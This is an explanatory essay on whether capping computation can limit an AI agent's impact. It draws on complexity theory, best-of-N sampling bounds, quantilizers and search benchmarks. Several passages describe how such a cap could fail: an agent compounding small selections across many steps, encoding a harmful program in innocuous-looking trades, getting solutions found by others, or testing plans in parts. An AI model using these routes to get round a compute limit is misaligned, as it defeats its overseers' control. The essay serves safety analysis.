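# Whether high-impact actions are hard to find, and whether a limit on computation can therefore limit what an AI agent does

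## Finding, checking and the argument for a compute cap

A compute cap is a limit on the amount of computation that an artificial intelligence (AI) system may use. One argument for a cap starts from the observation that many problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. If plans with very large effects on the world are like that, an AI agent (a system that chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal) will rarely find one when it has little computing power. Capping its computation would therefore also limit its effect on the world, whatever its goal. The argument takes its terms from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much time and memory it takes to solve problems. It also depends on claims outside that theory, about how rare powerful plans are and how hard they are to test.

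### A search problem and its checker

A search problem is the task of finding an object, such as a number, a route, a proof or a plan, that passes a given test. The checker is whatever determines whether an object passes, which may be a program, a simulation, a human judge or a trial in the world. The search effort is the computation, time and trials that the searcher uses before something passes.

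Subset sum is a standard small example. Take these twenty numbers:

12,407; 15,882; 19,346; 23,071; 27,598; 31,264; 34,919; 38,653; 42,187; 46,730; 51,325; 55,048; 59,876; 63,412; 67,139; 71,590; 76,233; 80,951; 85,467; 89,704.

The task is to pick some of the twenty numbers so that they add up to exactly 298,965. Each number is either in or out, which gives $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible subsets. The most direct method tries the subsets one after another, and if only one works, finding it takes about half a million tries on average. Checking a proposed subset takes at most nineteen additions and a comparison. Anyone can confirm with five additions that 15,882, 27,598, 46,730, 59,876, 63,412 and 85,467 add up to 298,965. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei calls this gap between finding and checking the asymmetry of verification, and gives sudoku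 and crossword puzzles as everyday examples.

The gap between finding and checking widens quickly as the list grows, because each further number doubles the count of subsets but adds only one addition to the longest check. With one hundred numbers, checking a subset takes at most ninety-nine additions, but there are about $10^{30}$ subsets, and a machine that tested a billion of them per second would need about forty trillion years to test them all.

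A faster method than trying every subset, called meet in the middle, splits the twenty numbers into two groups of ten, each with only 1,024 subsets. The computer lists the sum of every subset in each group and sorts the second list. Then, for each sum *s* in the first list, it looks for 298,965 − *s* in the second. In this example, it finds 90,210 in the first list and 208,755 in the second. It computes 2,048 sums instead of about a million. For *n* numbers, the work grows roughly as $2^{n/2}$ instead of $2^n$, so the machine above could handle one hundred numbers in about four weeks if it had room to store the lists.

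That is an enormous saving, but the growth is still exponential. Progress beyond $2^{n/2}$ has been slight. *Subset Sum via Partial Match* (Ye and Li, 2026) presents an algorithm whose running time grows as $2^{0.499999n}$. By that formula, a list would have to contain a million numbers for the algorithm to run twice as fast as one that takes $2^{n/2}$ steps.

### P, NP and NP-hardness

Complexity theorists classify problems by how fast the running time of the best algorithm grows with the size of the input, *n*. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time is at most a constant times a fixed power of *n*, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Doubling the input makes an $n^2$ algorithm take four times as long, while adding just one item to the input doubles the running time of a $2^n$ algorithm.

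P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can decide in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a checker can verify in polynomial time. The checker must also reject every certificate for a false "yes", as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* points out. NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial", as people often suppose. The yes-or-no form of subset sum asks whether any subset has the required total, and the certificate is the subset itself. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can decide the answer in polynomial time without a certificate.

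A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield a polynomial-time algorithm for every problem in NP. Subset sum is NP-hard, and so is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find a round trip through a set of cities within a given distance. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is NP-complete.

The P versus NP question asks whether the two classes are the same, that is, whether there must be a quick way to find a solution whenever one is quick to check. Most specialists think not, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP. The Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the question as unsolved and offers a million dollars for a resolution. Bill Gasarch, a complexity theorist, gives the usual reasons for the conjecture in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he writes with Lance Fortnow. Many people have looked for fast algorithms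 for NP-complete problems and failed, but he does not count this as mathematical evidence. He gives more weight to the fact that a fast algorithm for any one of these problems would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP, though he adds that this is not proof either.

Conjectures of this sort sometimes fail. The exponential time hypothesis, a close relative of P ≠ NP, concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy every condition in a list. Each condition requires at least one of three variables to have a stated value. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ for some constant *c* above zero, where *n* is the number of variables. In October 2026 OpenAI announced an algorithm that beats this bound. Anthropic (2026) then published its own in *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*,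 with an exponent that grows more slowly than *n*.

Fortnow had not verified the proof when he wrote Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), but he thought it safe to treat the hypothesis as false. He also stressed that the new running time is still far above polynomial, and that the method does not help with subset sum or the travelling salesman problem, because rewriting them as 3-SAT adds too many variables. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson reports that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent. It rose to 96 per cent after OpenAI and Anthropic released proofs of a similar statement about algebraic formulas in November.

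Anyone who wants to draw practical conclusions from P ≠ NP has to keep in mind two features of the conjecture.

It concerns how running time grows with input size, and gives no running time for any particular size. An algorithm that takes $n^{100}$ steps is polynomial but too slow to use, while an exponential one that takes $2^{n/1000}$ steps handles ten thousand items in about a thousand steps. The new 3-SAT algorithms illustrate the difference between growth rate and practical speed. OpenAI's bound has an exponent of the order of $n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}$. With logarithms to base two and the unstated constant set to one, this is still about 0.97*n* for a million variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat conflict-driven clause learning, a method that practical 3-SAT programs already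 use.

NP-hardness also concerns the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm solves *every* instance of subset sum, but most instances could still be easy. Suppose the list holds one hundred positive whole numbers, all below 100. No subset can add up to more than 9,900, so a computer can keep a table with one entry for each total up to 9,900 and go through it once for each number, marking the totals that can be reached. This takes about a million steps, although the list has $10^{30}$ subsets. Only instances with large numbers can be hard. The essay *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the same point more generally, saying that an NP-hardness result is about deterministic algorithms that must accept arbitrary instances.

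Some large instances of NP-hard problems can be solved with enough effort. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden with a length of 855,597 units. According to Eurasia Review, by June of that year researchers had established that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, which meant his route was within a hundredth of one per cent of the best possible. In May 2004 they proved that his route was the best possible. The full computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer.

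### What counts as a high-impact action

The Swedish tour illustrates the difference between finding a good solution and proving that no better one exists. The argument for a compute cap is about finding a solution that is good enough, so it needs a threshold for what counts as good enough.

The impact of an action is the size of the difference it makes to the world, compared with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. A high-impact action is an action or plan whose impact exceeds a stated threshold, which might be a million people without electricity for a day or a billion dollars changing hands. Its impact need not be the largest possible, so the agent does not have to show that it could not have done more. The effect can be good or bad, so plans that end an epidemic and plans that start one both count.

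The hit rate, *p*, is the chance that a single plan proposed by a given agent counts as high-impact at a given threshold. Raising the threshold lowers the hit rate. A better-informed agent may have a higher hit rate at the same threshold, so *p* depends on the agent as well as the world.

An agent's impact is different from the resources it consumes. A data centre that computes digits of pi for a year uses a great deal of electricity but barely changes the world, while a forged forty-word message that takes very few resources to send can set off a run on a bank. A compute cap restricts only a resource, so anyone arguing for a cap has to show that limiting computation also limits impact.

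### Three kinds of compute cap

Limits on computation come in three forms. A *training cap* limits the number of operations a developer can use to train a model, that is, to adjust its internal numbers to fit data before anyone uses it. A *per-output cap* limits the total computation that goes into one output, such as an answer or plan. A *rate cap* limits the number of operations per second.

These caps would have different effects on the search through subsets of the twenty numbers. Testing every subset directly takes up to about 20 million additions. Under a per-output cap of one million additions, a program could test some 52,600 subsets, about 5 per cent of the total, so if only one subset works, it would have a one in twenty chance of finding it. Under a rate cap of 10,000 additions per second, the program could finish the search in at most 33 minutes. A training cap would not affect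 this program, which involves no training, but it would affect a system that had to learn from examples how to search.

### The hardness argument

The hardness argument runs from the difficulty of search to a bound on impact. It has five premises.

1. High-impact plans are rare among the plans that an agent could propose, so finding one takes very many tries.
2. Checking a plan costs far less than finding one, so the price of impact is mostly the price of search.
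3. No cheap method finds such plans in the cases that arise.
4. The search cost does not fall faster than the cap tightens.
5. The agent pays for the search out of the capped budget.

The conclusion is that a low enough cap bounds impact, whatever the agent wants.

Premise 1 is about the hit rate, which is how often a random guess succeeds. In the subset-sum example, a guess succeeds about once in a million tries if only one subset works. Under the premise, plans for large effects are at least about as rare as working subsets are in this example.

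Under premise 2, checking a candidate takes little computation, so nearly all the computation in a search goes to the many candidates that fail. The cap has to be low enough to stop the agent from checking that many. Premise 2 also makes the argument resemble NP, whose definition requires that solutions can be checked quickly.

Premise 3 excludes short cuts. Under a cap of one million additions, direct search has a one-in-twenty chance of success, but meet in the middle solves the same problem in a few tens of thousands of steps. For plans in the world, the short cut might be a similar algorithm with a guarantee, or it might be a heuristic, which is a fast rule that usually finds a good solution but is not guaranteed to find the best one, or any at all. P versus NP also bears on this premise. If P = NP, every problem with a fast checker can be solved in polynomial time. P ≠ NP would give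 the premise only weak support, because it would establish only worst-case hardness. The phrase "in the cases that arise" requires something closer to average-case hardness, which means that no efficient method solves typical instances drawn from a stated distribution.

Premise 4 involves change over time. If a new technique cuts the compute needed to find high-impact plans by a factor of ten, an unchanged cap allows ten times as much effective search as before. The cap must be lowered by the same factor to give the same protection.

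Premise 5 concerns which computation counts toward the cap. Suppose someone else has already solved the subset-sum problem and gives the agent the six numbers. The agent then needs only five additions to confirm them and no search, and a cap on the agent's computation would not count any of the work done to find them.

If all five premises hold, a compute cap limits how many tries an agent gets at finding a high-impact action. Nearly all tries fail, so lowering the cap reduces the chance that any of them succeeds. The cap can't rule out success, because even an agent with a single try may guess well, but whoever sets the cap can lower it until the chance is as small as they want.

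A related but more general claim is that complexity limits what any intelligence can do. reggieraye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, holds that such limits would apply to every reasoner, evolved or engineered, while *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes that they would keep AI weak. The hardness argument concerns only what an agent can find with limited computation.

A compute cap is attractive because it requires no knowledge of the agent's goals. Many other ways of making an AI system safe depend on giving it the right goals or inspecting it to find out what its goals are, and a mistake in either may go unnoticed until the system acts. Enforcing a cap requires counting operations, so if the argument's premises hold, the cap gives the same protection whatever the agent's goals are. For the same reason, it cannot single out harmful plans. A cap low enough to keep a hostile agent from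 finding a way to start an epidemic may also keep a helpful agent from finding a way to end one.

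## What a limited number of tries can find

The protection that comes from high-impact plans being rare (premise 1) depends on how the agent searches. If it draws plans at random and learns nothing from its failures, the number of tries it needs grows in proportion to the rarity of the plans, and a cap on tries puts a firm upper limit on its chance of success. If it can use each failure to narrow the search, it may need very few tries, however rare the plans are.

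### Independent tries

Suppose an agent proposes *N* plans, drawing each one afresh from the same distribution, and each has a chance *p*, the hit rate, of being high-impact. A single plan misses with probability 1 − *p*. The draws are independent, so all *N* miss with probability $(1-p)^N$, and the chance that at least one hits is

$$1-(1-p)^N \le Np.$$

The upper bound *Np* is the sum of each plan's chance of hitting. This sum counts a run with two hits twice, so it is never lower than the chance of at least one hit.

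Take a hit rate of one in a billion ($p = 10^{-9}$) and a cap that allows a million tries ($N = 10^6$). Then *Np* is 0.001, and the agent has about a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a high-impact plan. At the same hit rate, other numbers of tries give these chances:

| Tries | Bound *Np* | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.1% | 0.09995% |
| 10 million | 1% | 0.995% |
| 100 million | 10% | 9.5% |
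| 1 billion | 100% | 63% |
| 10 billion | no limit | 99.995% |

While *Np* is well below one, the chance of success is almost proportional to the number of tries, so lowering the cap by a factor of ten makes success about ten times less likely. The bound becomes useless near a billion tries, which is the average number an uncapped agent would need. A cap on the rate of tries also weakens over time. An agent allowed a million tries a day can make 365 million in a year, which gives it a 31 per cent chance of at least one hit.

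### Choosing the best of N samples

Developers already use language models in this way. In best-of-*N* sampling, a model writes *N* answers to the same question, a scoring program rates them, and the user receives the highest-rated answer. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this method is often almost perfectly accurate when the scoring is perfect, but much less accurate when it is imperfect.

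Best-of-*N* sampling makes no plan more than *N* times as likely as it is in a single sample, even if the scores are perfect and the agent always recognises which sample serves it best. The agent can return only a plan it has sampled, and a plan with probability *x* in one sample appears among *N* samples with probability at most *Nx*. Likewise, if high-impact plans have a combined probability of *p* in one sample, the agent returns one of them with probability at most *Np*.

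The bound doesn't depend on how the agent ranks its samples, so it is the same for a helpful agent and a hostile one, and it holds even if the scoring has errors. For this kind of search, this proves that a cap works whatever the agent's goal is.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probabilities, on the assumption that no two outputs have the same score. Let *F*(*y*) be the chance that a single sample scores no higher than the output *y*, and let $F^-(y)$ be the chance that it scores strictly lower. The best of *n* samples is *y* when all of them score no higher than *y* and at least one does not score lower. This has probability

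$$F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n.$$

The difference between *F*(*y*) and $F^-(y)$ is the probability of *y* in one sample. The expression therefore factors into that probability times a sum of *n* terms, each at most one, which gives the *n*-fold limit. The same paper shows that the best of *n* samples beats a single fresh sample at most *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, because the fresh sample has at least a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of being the best of all *n* + 1.

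How much the best sample improves with more tries depends on how the scores are distributed. If they follow a bell curve, the expected best of *N* samples is about $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ standard deviations above the average when *N* is very large, a standard result given in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026). The expected best of a million samples is about 4.9 standard deviations above the average, and taking a thousand times as many samples raises that only to about 6.1. The paper also shows that a less accurate scorer needs more samples to do as well.

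But the impact of plans need not follow a bell curve. If the chance that a plan's impact exceeds *x* is proportional to 1/*x*, the largest impact among *N* plans typically grows in proportion to *N*, so with a thousand times as many tries, the largest impact is about a thousand times as large. The bound *Np* is valid for both distributions, but under the second, raising the threshold tenfold lowers the hit rate only tenfold.

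### Bits of selection and divergence

The limit can also be expressed in bits. Picking one sample out of *N* takes at most $\log_2 N$ bits, which is the number of yes-or-no answers needed to single it out. A million tries gives 19.9 bits of selection, slightly more than the information in four random letters. A plan with a probability of one in a billion takes 29.9 bits to single out. Each doubling of the number of tries adds one bit, so making up the ten-bit difference takes about a thousand times as many tries.

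Researchers who study best-of-*N* sampling more often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the ratio between an output's probability after selection and its probability before, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the outputs selected. The usual formula for best-of-*N*, with natural logarithms, is

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The derivation uses each sample's rank *u*, the share of the original distribution that scores below it. The ranks of ordinary samples are spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the rank of the best of *N* has density $Nu^{N-1}$. Since the ordinary ranks have density 1, $Nu^{N-1}$ is also the factor by which selection multiplies the probability at rank *u*. After selection, $\log u$ averages −1/*N*, so the logarithm of the factor averages $\log N - (N-1)/N$. The factor is largest at *u* = 1, where it equals *N*.

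Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. The best of *n* samples is the better output with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, so the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69. The formula gives 5.9 for a thousand samples. The formula is accurate when the model hardly ever produces the same output twice.

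The divergence formula and the *n*-fold limit belong to one family of bounds. *Rényi divergences* have an adjustable order, α, and a higher order gives more weight to the largest ratios. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds the divergence of best-of-*n* sampling at every order. The bound becomes the KL formula as α approaches one, and it approaches $\log n$, the logarithm of the *n*-fold limit, as α grows without limit.

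When high-impact plans are rare, limiting KL divergence from the original distribution is no substitute for limiting the number of tries. At an original hit rate of one in a billion, best-of-*N* sampling with a million samples proposes a high-impact plan 0.1 per cent of the time. The KL formula gives a divergence of 12.8 for that many samples. A system restricted only to the same divergence could propose a high-impact plan about 65 per cent of the time, and training that rewards a goal and penalises divergence might produce such a system. KL divergence is an average, so a limit on it still allows the system to multiply the probability of a few plans by hundreds of millions.

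### Quantilizers

In 2016, Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a paper on *quantilizers*, a design for AI agents that uses a limit of this kind. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution over actions, which might weight each action by how likely a human is to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction *q* of the distribution.

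The quantilizer never takes actions outside that fraction, and it is 1/*q* times as likely as the base distribution to take any action inside it. For any non-negative cost, its expected cost is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example that an agent choosing from the top 10 per cent has at most ten times the expected cost of the base distribution, and one choosing from the top 1 per cent at most a hundred times. It adds that quantilizers are optimal among strategies that keep cost within such a limit.

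The designer of a quantilizer needs to know only that harmful actions are rare in the base distribution, not which actions they are. A cap that allows *N* independent tries has a similar effect to setting *q* at 1/*N*. But the designer of a quantilizer chooses the base distribution for safety, while a capped agent samples from whatever distribution its training gave it.

The guarantee weakens when an agent makes many decisions in a row, because the limits on the individual decisions multiply. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent picks from the top tenth each time, each decision can make an outcome up to ten times as likely as random choice would, so nine decisions can make a sequence up to a billion times as likely. The guarantee then can't rule out a harmful sequence that random choice would produce once in a billion tries. Each decision may still look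 ordinary. For example, a program that buys or sells one share every minute does nothing unusual in any given minute, but its trades could spell out a harmful computer program in ones and zeros.

Best-of-*N* sampling has the same weakness. If an agent writes a plan in nine parts and takes the best of ten samples for each part, it draws only ninety samples, but the limit on the complete plan is again a billion. Beirami and colleagues note that choosing the best sample block by block generally reaches a similar balance between reward and divergence with a tenth as many samples per choice. Choosing block by block requires a scorer that can judge an unfinished plan.

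### What the bound assumes

The figure of 0.1 per cent depends on knowing the hit rate, which is difficult to measure when it is low. Suppose a tester draws a million plans from an agent and finds no high-impact plan. At 95 per cent confidence, the tester can conclude only that the hit rate is below about three in a million. At that rate, an agent with a million tries would find at least one high-impact plan 95 per cent of the time. To show with the same confidence that the agent's chance of finding one is at most 0.1 per cent, the tester would need to check about three billion samples and find no hits.

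The hit rate must also be small. If one plan in a thousand is high-impact, a million tries will find about a thousand high-impact plans, and keeping the chance of finding one to 0.1 per cent would mean allowing only one try. Similarly, MIRI says that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. A more capable model may also have a much higher hit rate than the one tested.

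Finally, the calculation assumes that failed tries do not improve later ones. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) distinguishes parallel methods such as best-of-*N*, which generate independent samples, from sequential methods, in which a model reasons step by step or revises an earlier answer, and from hybrids, which develop and refine several lines of reasoning. An agent that revises its plans draws each new one from a different distribution, so its hit rate can rise above the original *p*, and a bound calculated from that *p* no longer holds.

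### When a failed try leaves a clue

A lock with ten dials, each numbered from 0 to 9, has $10^{10}$ combinations. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, working through the combinations takes about five billion tries on average, and a million tries give a 0.01 per cent chance of opening it. If each dial also clicks when it reaches the right digit, turning one dial at a time takes at most ten tries per dial, or 100 in all. Turning all ten dials together takes at most ten tries, because each dial clicks separately.

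The click does not change the odds of a blind guess, which are still one in ten billion. A low hit rate alone therefore does not show that a search takes many tries. Premise 1 also depends on failures revealing little.

Singling out the right combination takes 33 bits of information. The first try on the silent lock yields about 3.5 billionths of a bit on average, because it is almost certain to fail, whereas the first try on one clicking dial yields nearly half a bit.

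Many cases lie between these two locks. Suppose the dials form groups, and a group clicks only when all its digits are right at once:

| Dials in each group | Most tries needed, one group at a time |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 500 |
| 5 | 200,000 |
| 10 | 10,000,000,000 |

Someone limited to one million tries can still open the first three locks. The number of tries needed grows exponentially with the size of each group, but only in proportion to the number of groups. An agent can therefore find a long plan in relatively few tries if it can test the plan in small parts.

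People search for complicated plans in much this way when they divide a goal into subgoals. If a plan has nine steps, and a random proposal for each step has a one in ten chance of being right, an agent that can judge only the finished plan needs a billion tries on average. If it can test each step separately, it needs about ten tries per step, or ninety in total. This works only if getting one step right does not undo another and the agent can tell when a step is right.

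In subset sum, partial success is no guide, because a subset whose total is close to the target may have few numbers in common with the right subset. Among the million subsets of the twenty numbers in the earlier example, dozens of wrong ones have totals within about thirty of the target, 298,965.

Partial feedback can also be a score for an unfinished attempt. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue evaluated over a hundred million positions per second. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues recount that DeepMind's AlphaGo evaluated orders of magnitude fewer, yet played Go at a superhuman level, even though Go has far more possible games than chess. One of AlphaGo's neural networks proposed promising moves, which raised the hit rate. Another scored the resulting positions, so the program could abandon a poor line of play long before the game ended.

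A gradient provides feedback on many choices at once. If a score changes smoothly with a set of adjustable numbers, its gradient shows how fast a small increase in each number would raise or lower the score. With a thousand numbers, there are $2^{1000}$ ways to choose up or down for each, but a single gradient gives the better direction for all of them. Developers train neural networks this way. According to Ellis-Mohr and colleagues, the backward pass, which computes the gradient, takes roughly twice as much computation as running the network forward once, however many adjustable numbers the network has.

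A gradient describes only the effects of small changes, so following it can lead to a point where every small change makes things worse, even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. It also requires a score that changes smoothly. A lock that gives no feedback on partly correct combinations has no such score, and neither does a plan whose effects appear only after the last step.

### Levin's universal search

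Even without clues, an agent can search for a *method* of solving the problem instead of guessing solutions directly. In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a general way to do this for any problem that has a checker. His universal search runs all possible computer programs side by side, giving shorter programs more time, and sends their outputs to the checker until one passes.

The search proceeds in rounds. In round *k*, each program of length *l* bits, up to *k*, runs for $2^{k-l}$ steps. In round 20, for example, a 10-bit program gets 1,024 steps and a 15-bit program gets 32. Each round takes about twice as long as the one before. If some program of length *l* finds a solution in *t* steps, including the time to check it, then with a suitable encoding of programs the whole search takes about

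$$2^l \times t$$

steps, up to a small constant factor.

Universal search works even if nobody knows the successful program in advance. For a given program, $2^l$ does not depend on the size of the problem, so as problems grow, the running time of universal search grows no faster than that of the best program for them. If P = NP, universal search already solves every solvable instance of subset sum in polynomial time.

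The constant makes it useless in practice. For a ten-byte program, which has 80 bits, the constant is $2^{80}$, or about $10^{24}$. Even if the program ran in a single step, a computer that executed a billion steps per second would take about 38 million years to complete the search. For a 100-byte program, which is still shorter than most useful ones, the constant is about $10^{241}$.

The factor $2^l$ expresses the rarity from premise 1, since a random string of *l* bits matches a particular program once in $2^l$ tries. A searcher that knows which programs are likely to work can give them more time and avoid much of this computation. Universal search assumes no such knowledge beyond a preference for short programs.

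### VERITAS, a benchmark built to remove clues

Wu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Evaluation Paradox*, tried to create tasks in which AI agents have to check the candidates one by one. Ordinary search conditions are unsuitable because an agent looking for a piano ballad from 2003 that lasts over four minutes can type those conditions into a search engine, whose index rules out most of the candidates.

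Their benchmark, VERITAS, uses hashes instead. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. Changing one letter of the text gives an unrelated string, and there is no feasible way to recover the text from the string. One of the easy tasks is to find which of Google's models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, has a name that matches a given hash. There are between 50 and 200 candidates. Hashing a name to check it takes almost no time, but a wrong name gives no hint about the right one, as with the silent lock.

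Wu and colleagues also give a simple model of success under a budget. Here *N* is the number of items in the search space, *k* the number of items that match, and *T* the number that the agent can examine. If it examines items at random and must find every match, its chance of success is

$$\frac{T}{N}\cdot\frac{T-1}{N-1}\cdots\frac{T-k+1}{N-k+1} \approx \left(\frac{T}{N}\right)^k.$$

An agent that examines 50 of 200 items has a 25 per cent chance of finding the match if there is only one, about a 6 per cent chance of finding both if there are two, and a 0.4 per cent chance of finding all of them if there are four. An agent with no limit on how many items it can examine has to go through half the list on average to find a single match, and four-fifths of it to find all four.

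The main experiment tested nine models with access to Google search, a page reader and Python. Medium tasks combine seven lists, and the agent has to work out which of the seven results has the given hash. In hard tasks, the hash belongs to a detail that the agent must look up for each item, such as the first line of a song. Extra hard tasks combine seven problems of that kind. The agent could run Python only once per attempt, so it could not go back for more candidates after a guess failed.

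The results, as the share of tasks that a model solved in at least one of four attempts, were as follows:

| Model | Medium | Hard | Extra hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.5% | 32.7% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 30.0% | 36.7% | 6.7% |
| Seven other models | 2.5–17.9% | 2.4–14.3% | 0–3.6% |

All nine models did worst on the extra hard tasks. But four of them, including Gemini 3 Pro, did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, which contradicts Wu and colleagues' statement that success fell consistently from each level to the next. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro date from 2025, and developers have released stronger models since.

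A separate experiment with Gemini 3 Pro varied the number of matches on tasks of the easy type. It found a single match in 43.0 per cent of runs. If that figure is taken as *T*/*N*, the model predicts the values in the last column:

| Matches to find | Measured success | Predicted by $(T/N)^k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% | 43.0% |
| 2 | 32.6% | 18.5% |
| 4 | 29.1% | 3.4% |
| 8 | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| 16 | 22.1% | 0.0001% |

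In these results, measured success levels off far above what the $(T/N)^k$ model predicts, although the paper presents them as a match. The curve it fits to them includes a floor of 22.1 per cent, which is also the rate at which Gemini 3 Pro listed every item. The paper attributes the floor to some runs listing all or nearly all the candidates while others fall short. For a run with the complete list, *T* equals *N*, so the number of matches makes no difference.

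Getting the complete list can take little work. In one run that the paper reproduces, the agent asks Hugging Face to list up to 2,000 of Google's models in a single request. The hash removes any clue about which candidate is right, but it doesn't make them hard to collect, and a computer can hash 2,000 names in well under a second. A cap on computation would hardly slow down a search this small.

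## What it costs to check a plan that acts on the world

A computer can add up six numbers or hash a name with very little computation. Premise 2 of the hardness argument assumes that checking a plan also takes little computation compared with finding one. But an agent that wants to black out a city or end an epidemic cannot check its plan against a hash. It has to run a program, simulate the consequences, ask for an expert's judgment or try the plan out.

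The price of a check matters because the agent also pays it for every plan that fails. Suppose writing a plan costs *g* units of computation, checking it costs *c*, and the cap allows *B* units in all. The agent can then write and check

$$N = \frac{B}{g+c}$$

plans. With a budget of a million units and a writing cost of one unit, free checks allow a million tries, while checks that cost 99 units each allow only 10,000. The agent's chance of success is at most *Np*, so the expensive checks have the same effect as a cap a hundred times lower.

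### Checks by a program

Checking takes the least computation when a program can do it. A proof checker, for example, confirms that each line of a formal proof follows from earlier lines. Unless it has a bug, it never accepts an invalid proof.

Tests of ordinary code also take little time, but they can pass wrong programs. A test suite checks a program's results on only a few inputs, so it passes any wrong program that gets those inputs right. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured how often this happens on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, using a more thorough test suite to decide which programs were correct. The original tests passed 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31 per cent of those by the much stronger GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rate rose almost in step with the model's accuracy, presumably because a stronger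 model's wrong programs are closer to being right. A checker that is good enough for one agent may therefore be too lenient for a more capable one. Where the checker gives a score instead of a pass or fail, Iyengar found that resetting the pass mark for each model removed the effect.

A program can check only what someone has specified. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, says in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that using a formal verification tool's language to specify what a piece of code should do takes at least as much work as writing the code. He adds that a security expert would still distrust the tool's assumptions.

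### Simulation and plans that depend on chance

A simulation lets an agent check a plan without carrying it out. If the outcome depends on chance, the agent needs to know how likely the plan is to succeed. *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* (Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 1998) proves that this probability can be very hard to calculate, even for an agent with a perfect model of the world.

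Their running example is a sand castle. Each attempt to dig a moat works half the time, and digging again does no harm if the moat already exists. An attempt to build the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 behind a moat and 1/4 without one. A plan to dig twice and then build can succeed in three ways:

| How the plan succeeds | Probability |
|---|---|
| The first dig makes a moat, and the castle stands | 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25 |
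| Only the second dig makes a moat, and the castle stands | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.125 |
| Neither dig works, but the castle stands anyway | 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 0.0625 |

The plan's chance of success is the sum of these, 0.4375. This sum has three terms, but each additional chance event can double the number of paths, just as each additional number in subset sum doubles the number of subsets.

If the model of the world lists every possible state, a computer can check a plan in polynomial time by keeping one probability per state and updating them all at each step, rather than following each path separately. But the list soon becomes too long to write down. A more compact model describes the world by facts that are true or false, such as whether there is a moat, and *n* facts give $2^n$ states. Littman and colleagues proved that, for compact models, deciding whether a plan's chance of success exceeds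 a given threshold is PP-complete, even if the plan has only one step.

PP stands for "probabilistic polynomial time". A typical PP-complete problem is to decide whether *most* ways of setting the variables in a logical formula make it true, whereas the corresponding NP problem is to decide whether *any* of them does. The proof turns such a formula into a plan with a single action, which sets every variable by a coin toss and reaches the goal if the formula is then true. The plan succeeds more than half the time exactly when most settings make the formula true. Every problem in NP is also in PP, so checking a plan of this kind is at least as hard as solving subset sum.

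This result applies to deciding exactly which side of a threshold the probability falls on. Estimating the probability is much easier, because a computer can quickly simulate one run of the plan using random coin tosses. About 9,500 runs of the sand-castle plan give an estimate that is within one percentage point of the truth 95 per cent of the time. A plan that involves a thousand facts needs about as many runs for the same precision, though each run takes longer. The number of runs becomes very large only for fine distinctions, such as telling a 50.0001 per cent chance from an even one, which takes about a trillion runs.

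An agent looking for a plan that is likely to work can ignore such distinctions, so the theorem does little to increase the computation its checks require. A more serious difficulty is that its model of the world may be wrong, and running a wrong model more times does not correct it.

### Expert judgment

Human experts check work slowly. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) hired mathematically trained annotators to grade 200 solutions that AI models had written to recent olympiad-level problems. The work took over 500 hours, including several rounds of review, or about two and a half hours per solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models, needed at most about 15 minutes to write a solution, so a careful human check took at least ten times as long.

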